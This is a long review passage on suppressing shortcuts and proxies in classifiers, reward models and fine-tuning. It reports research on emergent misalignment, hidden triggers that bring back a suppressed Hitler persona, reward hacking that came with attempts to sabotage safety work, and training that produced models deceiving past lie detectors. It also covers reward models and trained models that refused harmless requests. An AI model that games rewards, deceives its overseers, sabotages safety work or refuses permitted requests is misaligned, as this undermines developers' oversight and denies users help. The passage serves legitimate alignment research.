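Developers can also try to suppress shortcuts by adding a penalty on the model's weights to its training loss. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) examines when such penalties succeed. It divides a model's inputs into known causes of the outcome, unknown causes and shortcuts. Developers can exempt the known causes from the penalty,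 but they cannot tell unknown causes from shortcuts, so they have to penalize both.

In linear simulations, the penalties worked when the shortcut duplicated only known causes, because the model could get the same information from inputs without a penalty. They failed when the shortcut overlapped with unknown causes. Suppose the target is U1 + U2, where U1 and U2 are independent unknown causes with variance 1, and the shortcut S equals (U1 + U2)/√2. Using both causes with weights of 1 gives an L1 penalty of 2. Using S alone with a weight of √2 gives a penalty of only 1.41, so L1 leads the model to the shortcut. The L2 penalty is smallest with weights of 0.5 on each cause and 0.71 on S. In the simulations, L1 likewise put all the weight on the shortcut, while L2 spread it over the shortcut and the causes.

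Hong and colleagues also state that an L2 penalty can only reduce a shortcut's weight, but this is not always true when inputs are correlated. If S also contained a little noise, a model trained without a penalty on enough data would give it almost no weight, whereas an L2 penalty could raise its weight to nearly 0.71. In their own simulations, L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut overlapped with unknown causes.

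The only method that succeeded in all the linear simulations penalizes each input in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect. But Hong and colleagues set these estimates themselves, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for the other inputs, so they effectively specified which input to avoid. In a small neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut duplicated only known causes.

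A suitable penalty did work on a set of colored handwritten digits, where color matched the label in training and contradicted it in the test. However, the known causes came from a model trained on digits with random colors, so the method had already used data in which color did not predict the label.

### Which feature is the shortcut?

Developers can suppress a shortcut only if they know which feature it is, and they may not be able to tell from the training data. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features that predict a yes-or-no label. Half the data come from each of two sources, but nobody has recorded which source each data point came from. Overall, feature A matches the label 75 percent of the time and feature B 85 percent. Two explanations fit these data.

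| Explanation | A matches in source 1 | A matches in source 2 | B matches in source 1 | B matches in source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stable | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| B is stable | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

Under either explanation, both features match in 63.75 percent of the pooled examples, only A in 11.25 percent, only B in 21.25 percent and neither in 3.75 percent. More examples from the same pool therefore could not show which feature will remain reliable at a third source. Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data of this kind, another causal model with different stable features produces the same data.

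Alavi includes a short proof that no classifier can be more than 50 percent accurate under both causal models on inputs where A and B point to different labels. On these inputs, the correct label is the one A indicates if A is the core feature, and the opposite one if B is. Each answer the classifier gives is therefore right under one causal model and wrong under the other, so its accuracies under the two add up to 100 percent.

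Lin and colleagues studied the problem using two sets of colored digits. The stable feature was shape in one set and color in the other. In both tests, the unstable feature matched the label only 10 percent of the time. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Shape is stable | Color is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF, which gives more weight to an early model's mistakes | 21.2 | 74.2 |
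| EIIL, which guesses the sources | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, which uses the true sources | 66.4 | 84.7 |

Each of the first three methods did well on one set and badly on the other. EIIL assumes that an ordinarily trained model relies mainly on the shortcut. That is true when color is the shortcut, as in the usual version of this benchmark. When color is the stable feature, EIIL suppresses it and leaves the classifier relying on shape. IRM succeeded on both sets because the source labels show which feature's match with the class label changes between sources.

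## Suppressing proxies in reward models and reinforcement learning

Image classifiers learn from labels, but a request for advice has no single correct answer to use as a label. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, to predict these choices. In the standard formula, a person prefers response A to response B with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 1 point higher than B, this probability is 73 percent, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88 percent.

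During reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually a copy from before this training. At the exact optimum, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(score/β). With β = 0.5, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 1 point higher, it becomes about seven times as likely as the other. Best-of-N selection, a simpler way to use a reward model, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

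More than one reward function can fit the same human comparisons. If the responses people prefer are usually both longer and better, a reward model can fit those choices by scoring length, quality or a mixture of the two, much as a model could rely on either of the two equal inputs in the earlier example.

### Why length, confidence and flattery earn reward

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how these proxies arise. Longer responses are sometimes more complete, and a language model that applied the rule "prefer the longer response" matched 57 to 58 percent of human choices in two large datasets. People also tend to rate responses lower for expressing uncertainty, and they notice fewer factual errors in assertive text. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer.

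The proxies are also correlated with each other. Language models often write more when they are unsure because they add qualifications. A penalty on length therefore discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. Flattery may be linked to length as well. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users thought the poster was at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for the model and the post. But when the models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the verdict was not reliably associated with response length.

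*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including some of the highest rated. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average. The test for length bias used school math problems, each with a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that judged only correctness would prefer both correct versions to the incorrect solution equally often. An older reward model favored the padded version, but several newer ones penalized it and sometimes preferred the shorter, incorrect solution. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, and had apparently overcorrected.

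Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the reward models. To find a direction for length, they subtracted the model's average activation on short correct solutions from its average on padded ones. Removing each activation's component along this direction reduced the length bias. The method also worked for hedging and for the position of an answer in a list, but it did not work well for flattery or for a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. They suggest that these last two biases are entangled with other features, so removing a single direction may redirect the biases.

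### Audit data and the model's own responses

A single-axis mitigation, as Lamparth and colleagues define it, reduces a reward model's reliance on one feature. To measure reliance, they take a fixed collection of prompts and responses, and fit the reward as a weighted sum of features such as length, confidence and flattery. The weight gᵢ is the reliance on feature φᵢ. The simplest mitigation subtracts that feature's contribution:

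new reward = old reward − gᵢ·φᵢ.

If each word adds 0.02 points, subtracting the effect of length takes 6 points from a 300-word response and 2 from a 100-word response. On the fixed collection, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged.

That collection is the audit distribution. The policy distribution consists of prompts paired with the responses that the trained language model (the policy) writes. Developers usually test a mitigation on audit data, but its effects in use depend on the policy distribution.

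Changing a reward changes the responses that the language model writes, so the relevant test data do not exist until training is over. With the image classifiers, by contrast, suppressing the background in UrbanCars changed a classifier's answers but not the pictures it received, and researchers could build every combination of shortcuts in advance.

Reinforcement learning also searches for high scores, which can make rare responses common. With β = 0.02, a response that the reference model produces a million times less often than another would become equally likely at the exact optimum if it scored only 0.28 points higher. Actual training may stop well short of the optimum, but it moves in that direction, as in Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy. The search can still produce the behavior developers want. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or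 Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that using a lie detector to help label preferences produced honest models under some conditions and models that deceived without being detected under others. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught more lies, the penalty for moving away from an honest reference model was stronger, and the model explored less during training.

A proxy can become more common in a model's responses even if the reward's weight on it stays the same. Suppose the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, and the reference model's longer responses contain more hedges. Rewarding length then encourages hedging, which holds confidence down. If developers remove length from the reward, responses become more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Suppressing one shortcut in Alavi's linear classifier also left the other weights unchanged,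 but a classifier doesn't produce its own inputs, so the other shortcuts couldn't become more common in them.

### A taxonomy of outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a mitigation by comparing the model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether the true reward, meaning what the developers want, went up or down, and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if it does not affect the true reward when the other features are held fixed.

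| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Contaminated success is easy to mistake for success because the model has improved overall. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large, in which case a smaller one would help, or because the feature carries real information about quality, in which case even a small correction can do harm. Developers can tell these cases apart by applying, say, a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction and measuring the true reward each time.

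The taxonomy counts any change in another spurious feature as "substitution", even a decrease, so the term covers more than a shift of reliance from one proxy to another. The outcome can also depend on which audit data developers used to estimate the correction. A correction based on human judgments may succeed where one based on an AI judge's preferences fails, because people and AI judges respond to length differently.

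### A length penalty and its side effects

To test whether substitution occurs in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The language model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training favored those that scored above the average of the four. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of response (a token is a word or part of a word). They trained four copies at each penalty, with different seeds, for 600 steps each.

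They then gave the models 1,000 trivia questions and asked for an answer to each, with the probability that it was correct. They also gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
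| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on trivia | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers given up | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The larger penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but the models also became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Models trained without a penalty had about the same confidence and trivia accuracy as before training, so the penalty caused these changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution. The multiple-choice test showed no harm, and the change in flattery, measured by how often models gave up correct answers, was not statistically significant.

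The evidence that the penalty harmed the models is stronger than the evidence about how it did so. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. It isn't clear why a length penalty would reduce the accuracy of trivia answers, which are usually only a few words long. The researchers did not check whether the reward model favored confidence in the responses that the trained models actually wrote, or whether the penalty led to more refusals. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

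The larger penalty also did more than cancel a bias toward longer responses. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers had capped them at 256 tokens during training. With the larger penalty, responses were 22 tokens shorter than before training. The experiment therefore tests a strong push toward brevity, and a penalty just large enough to keep the original length might have done less harm. The smaller penalty nearly kept the original length, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

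The side effects may differ in other settings. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Miao and colleagues trained three other language models with the same kind of penalty. An AI judge's ratings still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was that the models were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered. However, the evidence for these refusals was a set of examples, and the experiment did not compare them with refusals by models trained without a penalty.

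### Corrections that pass the audit

A correction can also fail on the feature it targets. In 2025, Huang and colleagues published a method that fits a smooth curve relating reward to length across many prompts, then subtracts the curve from the reward. This removes most of the overall correlation by design, but best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and reward can still be correlated with length among those responses.

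For example, suppose one prompt has responses of 100 and 200 words that both score 1, and another has responses of 300 and 400 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference to the score within either prompt, but the best-fitting line across all four responses rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line from the scores removes the overall correlation but creates a bias toward short responses, since the longer response to each prompt now scores 0.8 points less than the shorter one.

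Lamparth and colleagues tested this curve method and the activation method of Fein and colleagues on five reward models. For each of 512 general prompts, they sampled 64 responses from a small language model and had each reward model choose one. The curve method reduced the average size of the overall correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. The table gives the average correlation among responses to the same prompt and how often, after adjusting for length, an AI judge preferred the corrected reward model's choices to the original's.

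| Reward model | Original correlation | After curve method | After activation method | Wins, curve method | Wins, activation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

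After the curve method, the scores of three of the five reward models correlated more strongly with length within prompts than before, always in favor of shorter responses. The activation method weakened this correlation in all five, but a weaker correlation did not always mean better choices. With the activation method, the AllenAI reward model had almost no correlation left and still lost more often than it won, while the smallest Skywork model did slightly better after the curve method despite having the strongest remaining correlation. On math problems, the curve method reduced the accuracy of the AllenAI model's choices from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. Most of the other differences are small, and nobody measured confidence or flattery in the chosen responses, so these results cannot distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

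### Thirty published mitigations

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or related training methods. None included enough evidence to establish success as the taxonomy defines it.

- In five works, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For two of them, the methods in the table above, this evidence comes from the new tests.
- Twelve others reported improvement in the responses of a trained or selected model, but didn't check a full list of other proxies.
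- The remaining thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on the true reward of such responses.

Bu and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method that balances the training data so that longer responses no longer win more often, and it made the model worse. The resulting model won 25 percent of comparisons with the uncorrected model and lost 45 percent. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning. This suggests that the method overcorrected, though a shift to another proxy is also possible.

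Among the twelve, a method by Tianqi Liu and colleagues (2025) raised a model's win rate on a standard test from 33.5 to 52.5 percent while shortening its responses. They tracked no proxy other than length, so this could be a success or a contaminated success. Lamparth and colleagues add that harmful substitution is also possible, because a win rate is only a stand-in for the true reward. Their standard is demanding, and such a large gain is still some evidence of real improvement. The survey covers what researchers reported and doesn't estimate how often mitigations fail.

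One of the thirteen hints at substitution. George Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted preference data to reduce several biases, and accuracy on an easy set of safety questions fell by 44 percentage points. They traced the drop to pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful response to a short refusal. Giving such pairs less weight seems to have made the reward model favor refusals of harmless requests.

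### Why audit scores cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the audit distribution can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true reward of every response in the audit data. The proof constructs four situations with identical audit data and different outcomes.

1. Describe each response by its length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality, and the learned reward is the sum of all three. In the audit data, the three features are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.
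2. The mitigation removes length, which leaves confidence plus quality. Everything a score could use is now fixed: the responses, their features, the true reward, and the learned reward before and after the correction.
3. Vary only the reference model. In its responses, the features have the same means and variances as in the audit data, but length may be correlated with confidence or quality.
4. At the optimum, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −r/β, where r is the correlation between length and confidence in the reference model's responses. Average quality changes by the same formula, with the correlation between length and quality.

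With β = 1, four reference models give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The original proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence in the middle two rows, so confidence falls there. With a correlation of −0.5, confidence rises instead, as "substitution" ordinarily implies, and the proof works the same way.

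The result depends on a mismatch between the audit data and the reference model. A developer who knows β and audits the reference model's own responses can estimate what the models trained before and after the correction would do, by weighting each response by e^(score/β) with the original score for one and the corrected score for the other. These estimates become unreliable when training favors responses that the reference model rarely produces, because the sample contains few or none of them.

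Like the theorem about evaluation simulators, this one shows that a failure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Audit scores have some predictive value. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on preference data with different amounts of error, then used each to select responses and to train a language model. Accuracy on a standard audit had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning.

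Metrics based only on rankings also don't measure the scale of a reward model's scores. If a correction halves every difference between scores, the reward model still ranks all responses in the same order, but reinforcement learning behaves as if β had doubled. The trained model then stays closer to the reference model, and its true reward can change.

### What evidence would suffice

A companion theorem shows that developers can determine the outcome by measuring how the true reward and every other spurious feature changed in the trained models' responses. The proof is short because these quantities define the taxonomy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two reference models, using best-of-N selection or a short period of reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with accuracy.

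Both requirements are difficult to meet. Developers use learned rewards largely because they cannot measure the true reward of open-ended responses, so they have to rely on indirect measures such as trivia accuracy. In the length-penalty experiment, a developer who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm. The list of features is also never complete, so a good result rules out substitution only among the proxies that someone thought to measure.

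Averages can miss changes too. If a model became 10 points more confident on questions it usually gets wrong and 10 points less confident on an equal number it usually gets right, its average confidence would stay the same. Conditional retention would be even harder to detect from averages, because a behavior that persists only under a rare trigger hardly affects them.

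## Suppressing unwanted traits when language models are fine-tuned

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, and the model may learn more from them than its developers meant to teach. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that results from training on narrowly harmful data. The data fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (act maliciously), much as the cheese transcripts in the earlier experiment fit two different tastes.

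Training examples can cause emergent misalignment without being obviously harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore cause part of the effect by overwriting earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain.

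### Looking for the narrow lesson

If both lessons fit the data, a different training run might learn the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a search for such a run. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under each of 29 learning schedules, which control how the size of the training steps changes over time. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score on unrelated questions than the other.

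With 24 test questions, the largest advantage of this kind was between 10 and 19 points out of 100, depending on the questions and the measure. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1.5 and 4.1 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. None of the schedules kept the training loss low while clearly improving broad alignment. In general, the better a run fit the financial advice, the more misaligned the model became.

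The search covered only one model and one dataset, and a new schedule is a mild change, so other kinds of training might still find the narrow lesson. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, which found the broad solution easier to reach than the narrow one. Simplicity bias would explain this if "give harmful advice" takes fewer bits to specify than "give harmful advice about money, and behave well otherwise".

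### Four ways to suppress a trait

In inoculation prompting, developers request the unwanted trait during training and drop the request afterward. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math problems with answers in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. To teach the model to use capitals but not Spanish, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, then tested the model without that line. It answered in English and still often used capitals.

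Tan and colleagues suggest that the request makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model less. As a simplified illustration, suppose the model chooses only between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability p. Each Spanish example raises the model's score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without the request and 0.99 with it, the request makes the push toward Spanish 99 times weaker and leaves the push toward capitals unchanged.

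In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a shortcut like those in image classifiers. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in their training data but tended to have low ones in the test data. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt to rate such reviews higher, then removed the instruction after training, the model relied on the shortcut much less. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut.

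Prompts that brought out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training usually suppressed it better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, no prompt brought out the behavior. Small changes in wording can still matter a lot. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

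Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared this method with three others. One of these, preventative steering, supplies the unwanted trait through the model's activations instead of its prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair meant to elicit the trait and the other its opposite. The researchers took the difference between the model's average activations on its responses to the two kinds of prompt as a vector for the trait, much as Fein and colleagues had found one for length. They added five times this vector to the residual stream at one layer during fine-tuning, then removed it afterward. If fitting the training examples requires an activation of 5 in the vector's direction and the added vector already supplies it, fine-tuning doesn't need to change the weights to produce it, and the activation returns to 0 when the vector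 is removed. Without the vector, fine-tuning would change the weights to produce that activation.

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite and makes the trait's directions unavailable. Riché and colleagues compared the activations of a model with and without the trait and found the main directions in which they differed. An AI judge then read the texts that activated each direction most and picked the directions related to the trait. If the columns of a matrix Q are these directions, at right angles and of length 1, training replaces each activation h with

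h − QQᵀh.

For example, removing the single direction (1, 0) from the activation (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). Nothing along the removed direction can affect the loss, so training cannot reduce the loss by using it. After training, the developers stop removing the directions.

A KL penalty doesn't represent the unwanted trait at all. It adds a term to the training loss that keeps the model close to its original version on neutral data:

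total loss = task loss + λ · KL(new model ‖ original model).

The penalty applies to wanted and unwanted changes alike. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a French reply to a neutral question from 0.01 to 0.99, the divergence for that choice is about 4.5 nats. It would be the same if the reply were malicious instead of French.

Longer training can undo suppression. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that in some cases more passes through the data reduced the effect of inoculation prompting. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that penalizes selected internal features linked to emergent misalignment. The method suppressed the misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training, even though the penalty was still in place. Further training may have produced the misalignment through features that were not penalized, which would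 be a form of substitution inside the network.

### Inoculation adapters

Inoculation prompting has little effect when a prompt cannot bring out the trait, for example because the model refuses or lacks the ability. Riché and colleagues therefore replace the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove. The method has three steps.

1. Train an inoculation adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
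2. Attach it, freeze it, and train a second adapter on the real data, which show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the second one.

In one setup, the model's fine-tuning data were recommendations about extreme sports, many of them dangerous, translated into French. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not emergent misalignment. They trained the inoculation adapter on ordinary chat questions with malicious answers, not on the sports data.

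Riché and colleagues also built two variants with gates, which are small trained components that adjust an adapter's strength for each token. In the gated variant, the gates weaken only the inoculation adapter. In the complementary variant, strengthening one adapter weakens the other.

The comparison covered nine setups and models from five families. The unwanted traits included flattery, hate speech, a poetic style and emergent misalignment from three sources. To average over the setups, the researchers rescaled each trait so that 0 was its level before fine-tuning and 1 was its level after training, using clean data for the wanted trait and the mixed data without protection for the unwanted one.

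| Method | Wanted trait kept | Unwanted trait suppressed | New triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Less than with prompting or steering | Most strongly | None found |
| Gated | About as much as with steering | More than with steering | A few, weak |
| Complementary gates | About as much as with no protection | About as much as with steering | Several, clearly visible |

No method was best at everything. On average, none of the older methods beat the adapter variants on one trait without doing worse on the other. Concept ablation and the KL penalty did worse than prompting and steering, and the penalty did worst. This partly reflects the test's design, which also required the wanted trait to spread to new inputs. A KL penalty might be more useful to a developer who wanted to teach a narrow skill and change nothing else.

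The size of the adapters' advantage is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking changed from setup to setup. The researchers also trained with a single random seed by default, so the differences may partly be due to chance. But they gave the older methods an advantage. For prompting and steering, they reported the best of three versions in each of four setups, and for the KL penalty, the best of three strengths in all nine. For their own method, they used the first adapter they trained.

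The clearest gains came in three setups where prompts could not bring out the unwanted trait. In one, the training answers were in French but encoded with a cipher that shifted the first letter of each word by 7 places in the alphabet, the second by 8, and so on, so "chat" became "jpjd". The models never saw an unencoded French word during training. With any of the three adapter variants, they still learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not stop them from learning the cipher.

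### Suppressed traits that return

Dubiński and colleagues tested several ways of preventing emergent misalignment and found conditional retention after each one. The models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a question resembled the harmful training data. The first three rows of the table are for GPT-4o and the last is for GPT-4.1.

| Training | Misaligned answers, standard questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
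|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes without fish | 0% | 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% if the answer must be a Python string |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% with the same cue |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% if the user mentions preparing a class |

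The recipe data show why this happens. Every poisonous recipe contained fish and no harmless recipe did, so the data rule out "always do harm" but not "do harm when fish or the sea comes up." Adding harmless chats to insecure code leaves a similar rule possible. Training on harmless chats after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, but misaligned answers were still about ten times as common with the cue as without it. In the teaching example, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time with the cue, so the effect also depends on the model.

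Inoculation prompting can itself create a trigger, because every harmful example then contains the same request. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers to personal questions that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. When asked their name in the format of the 90 answers, the models called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time. Repeating the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" suppressed the persona in nine of ten runs, and in seven of them it appeared at most 1 percent of the time.

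When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The persona also returned at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90 percent depending on the seed. The training data contained the inoculation prompt in only one form, so it did not determine whether the prompt's meaning, wording or general shape should trigger the behavior. After training with a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very close to that one brought the persona back.

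*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and marks it with an invented word. Prompts that contained the word still increased misbehavior. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with English synonyms often increased it too, though the effect varied widely between seeds.

Developers can make such triggers weaker or rarer. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests stratified inoculation prompting, which applies the inoculation prompt to only some of the training data. When prompts didn't ask for the unwanted trait, models trained this way showed less of it than models trained with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33, though some of the trait remained. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes a further round of training in which the model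 sees the inoculation prompt but is trained to give the responses it gives without it.

Discarding an inoculation adapter removes the trigger, since users can't restore it with a prompt. Riché and colleagues looked for other triggers in three setups, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the topic of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting showed the unwanted trait under all four kinds of prompt, while models trained with the plain adapter showed no new triggers. In two of the setups, an automated auditor also held 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models, and the researchers gave every model the prompts that had caused the most harm. These prompts did not make the models trained with plain or gated adapters significantly more misaligned than the original model. Riché and colleagues call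 this weak evidence, since an auditor can miss a rare trigger.

### Does the wording matter?

Riché and colleagues describe another reason the results of inoculation prompting are hard to interpret. If every training example contains the same prompt, a model can tie anything it learns to that prompt, whatever the prompt is about. Removing the prompt for the test would then weaken everything the model learned, including the unwanted trait, so inoculation would appear to have worked. If this were the whole explanation, an unrelated prompt would work as well as an inoculation prompt, and the wanted trait would weaken too.

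Most of the direct tests count against such a strong claim. When Wichers and colleagues trained models on code that cheated its tests, four instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than instructions to cheat. For insecure code, Tan and colleagues compared two very similar prompts, and only the one that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced emergent misalignment.

Two results suggest that part of the measured benefit may come from the confound, the change between training and test. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, although this did not happen with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. Riché and colleagues found that an adapter trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait less than the proper adapter did, but in several setups it still reduced both traits. To estimate how much of the benefit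 comes from the confound, a developer would have to compare against an unrelated prompt and check whether the model still learns the wanted trait.

### Reward hacking in production training

Most of these experiments fine-tuned models on fixed sets of responses. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, which studied reinforcement learning under more realistic conditions. They gave models information about reward hacks, ways to score well without doing the task, then trained them in environments that allowed such hacks. The models learned to exploit the rewards. At about the same point in training, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work, according to a summary by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial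 Models*.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then used an inoculation prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Riché and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, even though the models still learned to hack. Inoculation had largely, but not completely, separated the narrow behavior from the broad one. Ordinary safety training based on human feedback also left some misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues note depended on the context. This is conditional retention in a setting close to real use.

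In production training, unlike in most fine-tuning experiments, the model learns from its own responses and writes out its reasoning, and both differences might make inoculation safer. Dubiński and colleagues tested both on models trained to answer trivia questions with obvious lies. When GPT-4.1 learned from another model's lies, it gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time under the exact inoculation prompt. When it learned from its own lies, that rate fell to about 12 percent, and related or opposite prompts no longer caused any misaligned answers. Learning from its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem without eliminating it.

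### When good behavior spreads

If models tend to learn broad lessons from training, rewarding good behavior in some situations should also improve it in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in 2026 by replacing 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety and benefit than a model trained with the same amount of compute on the usual data alone. None of these evaluations were part of its training. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant.

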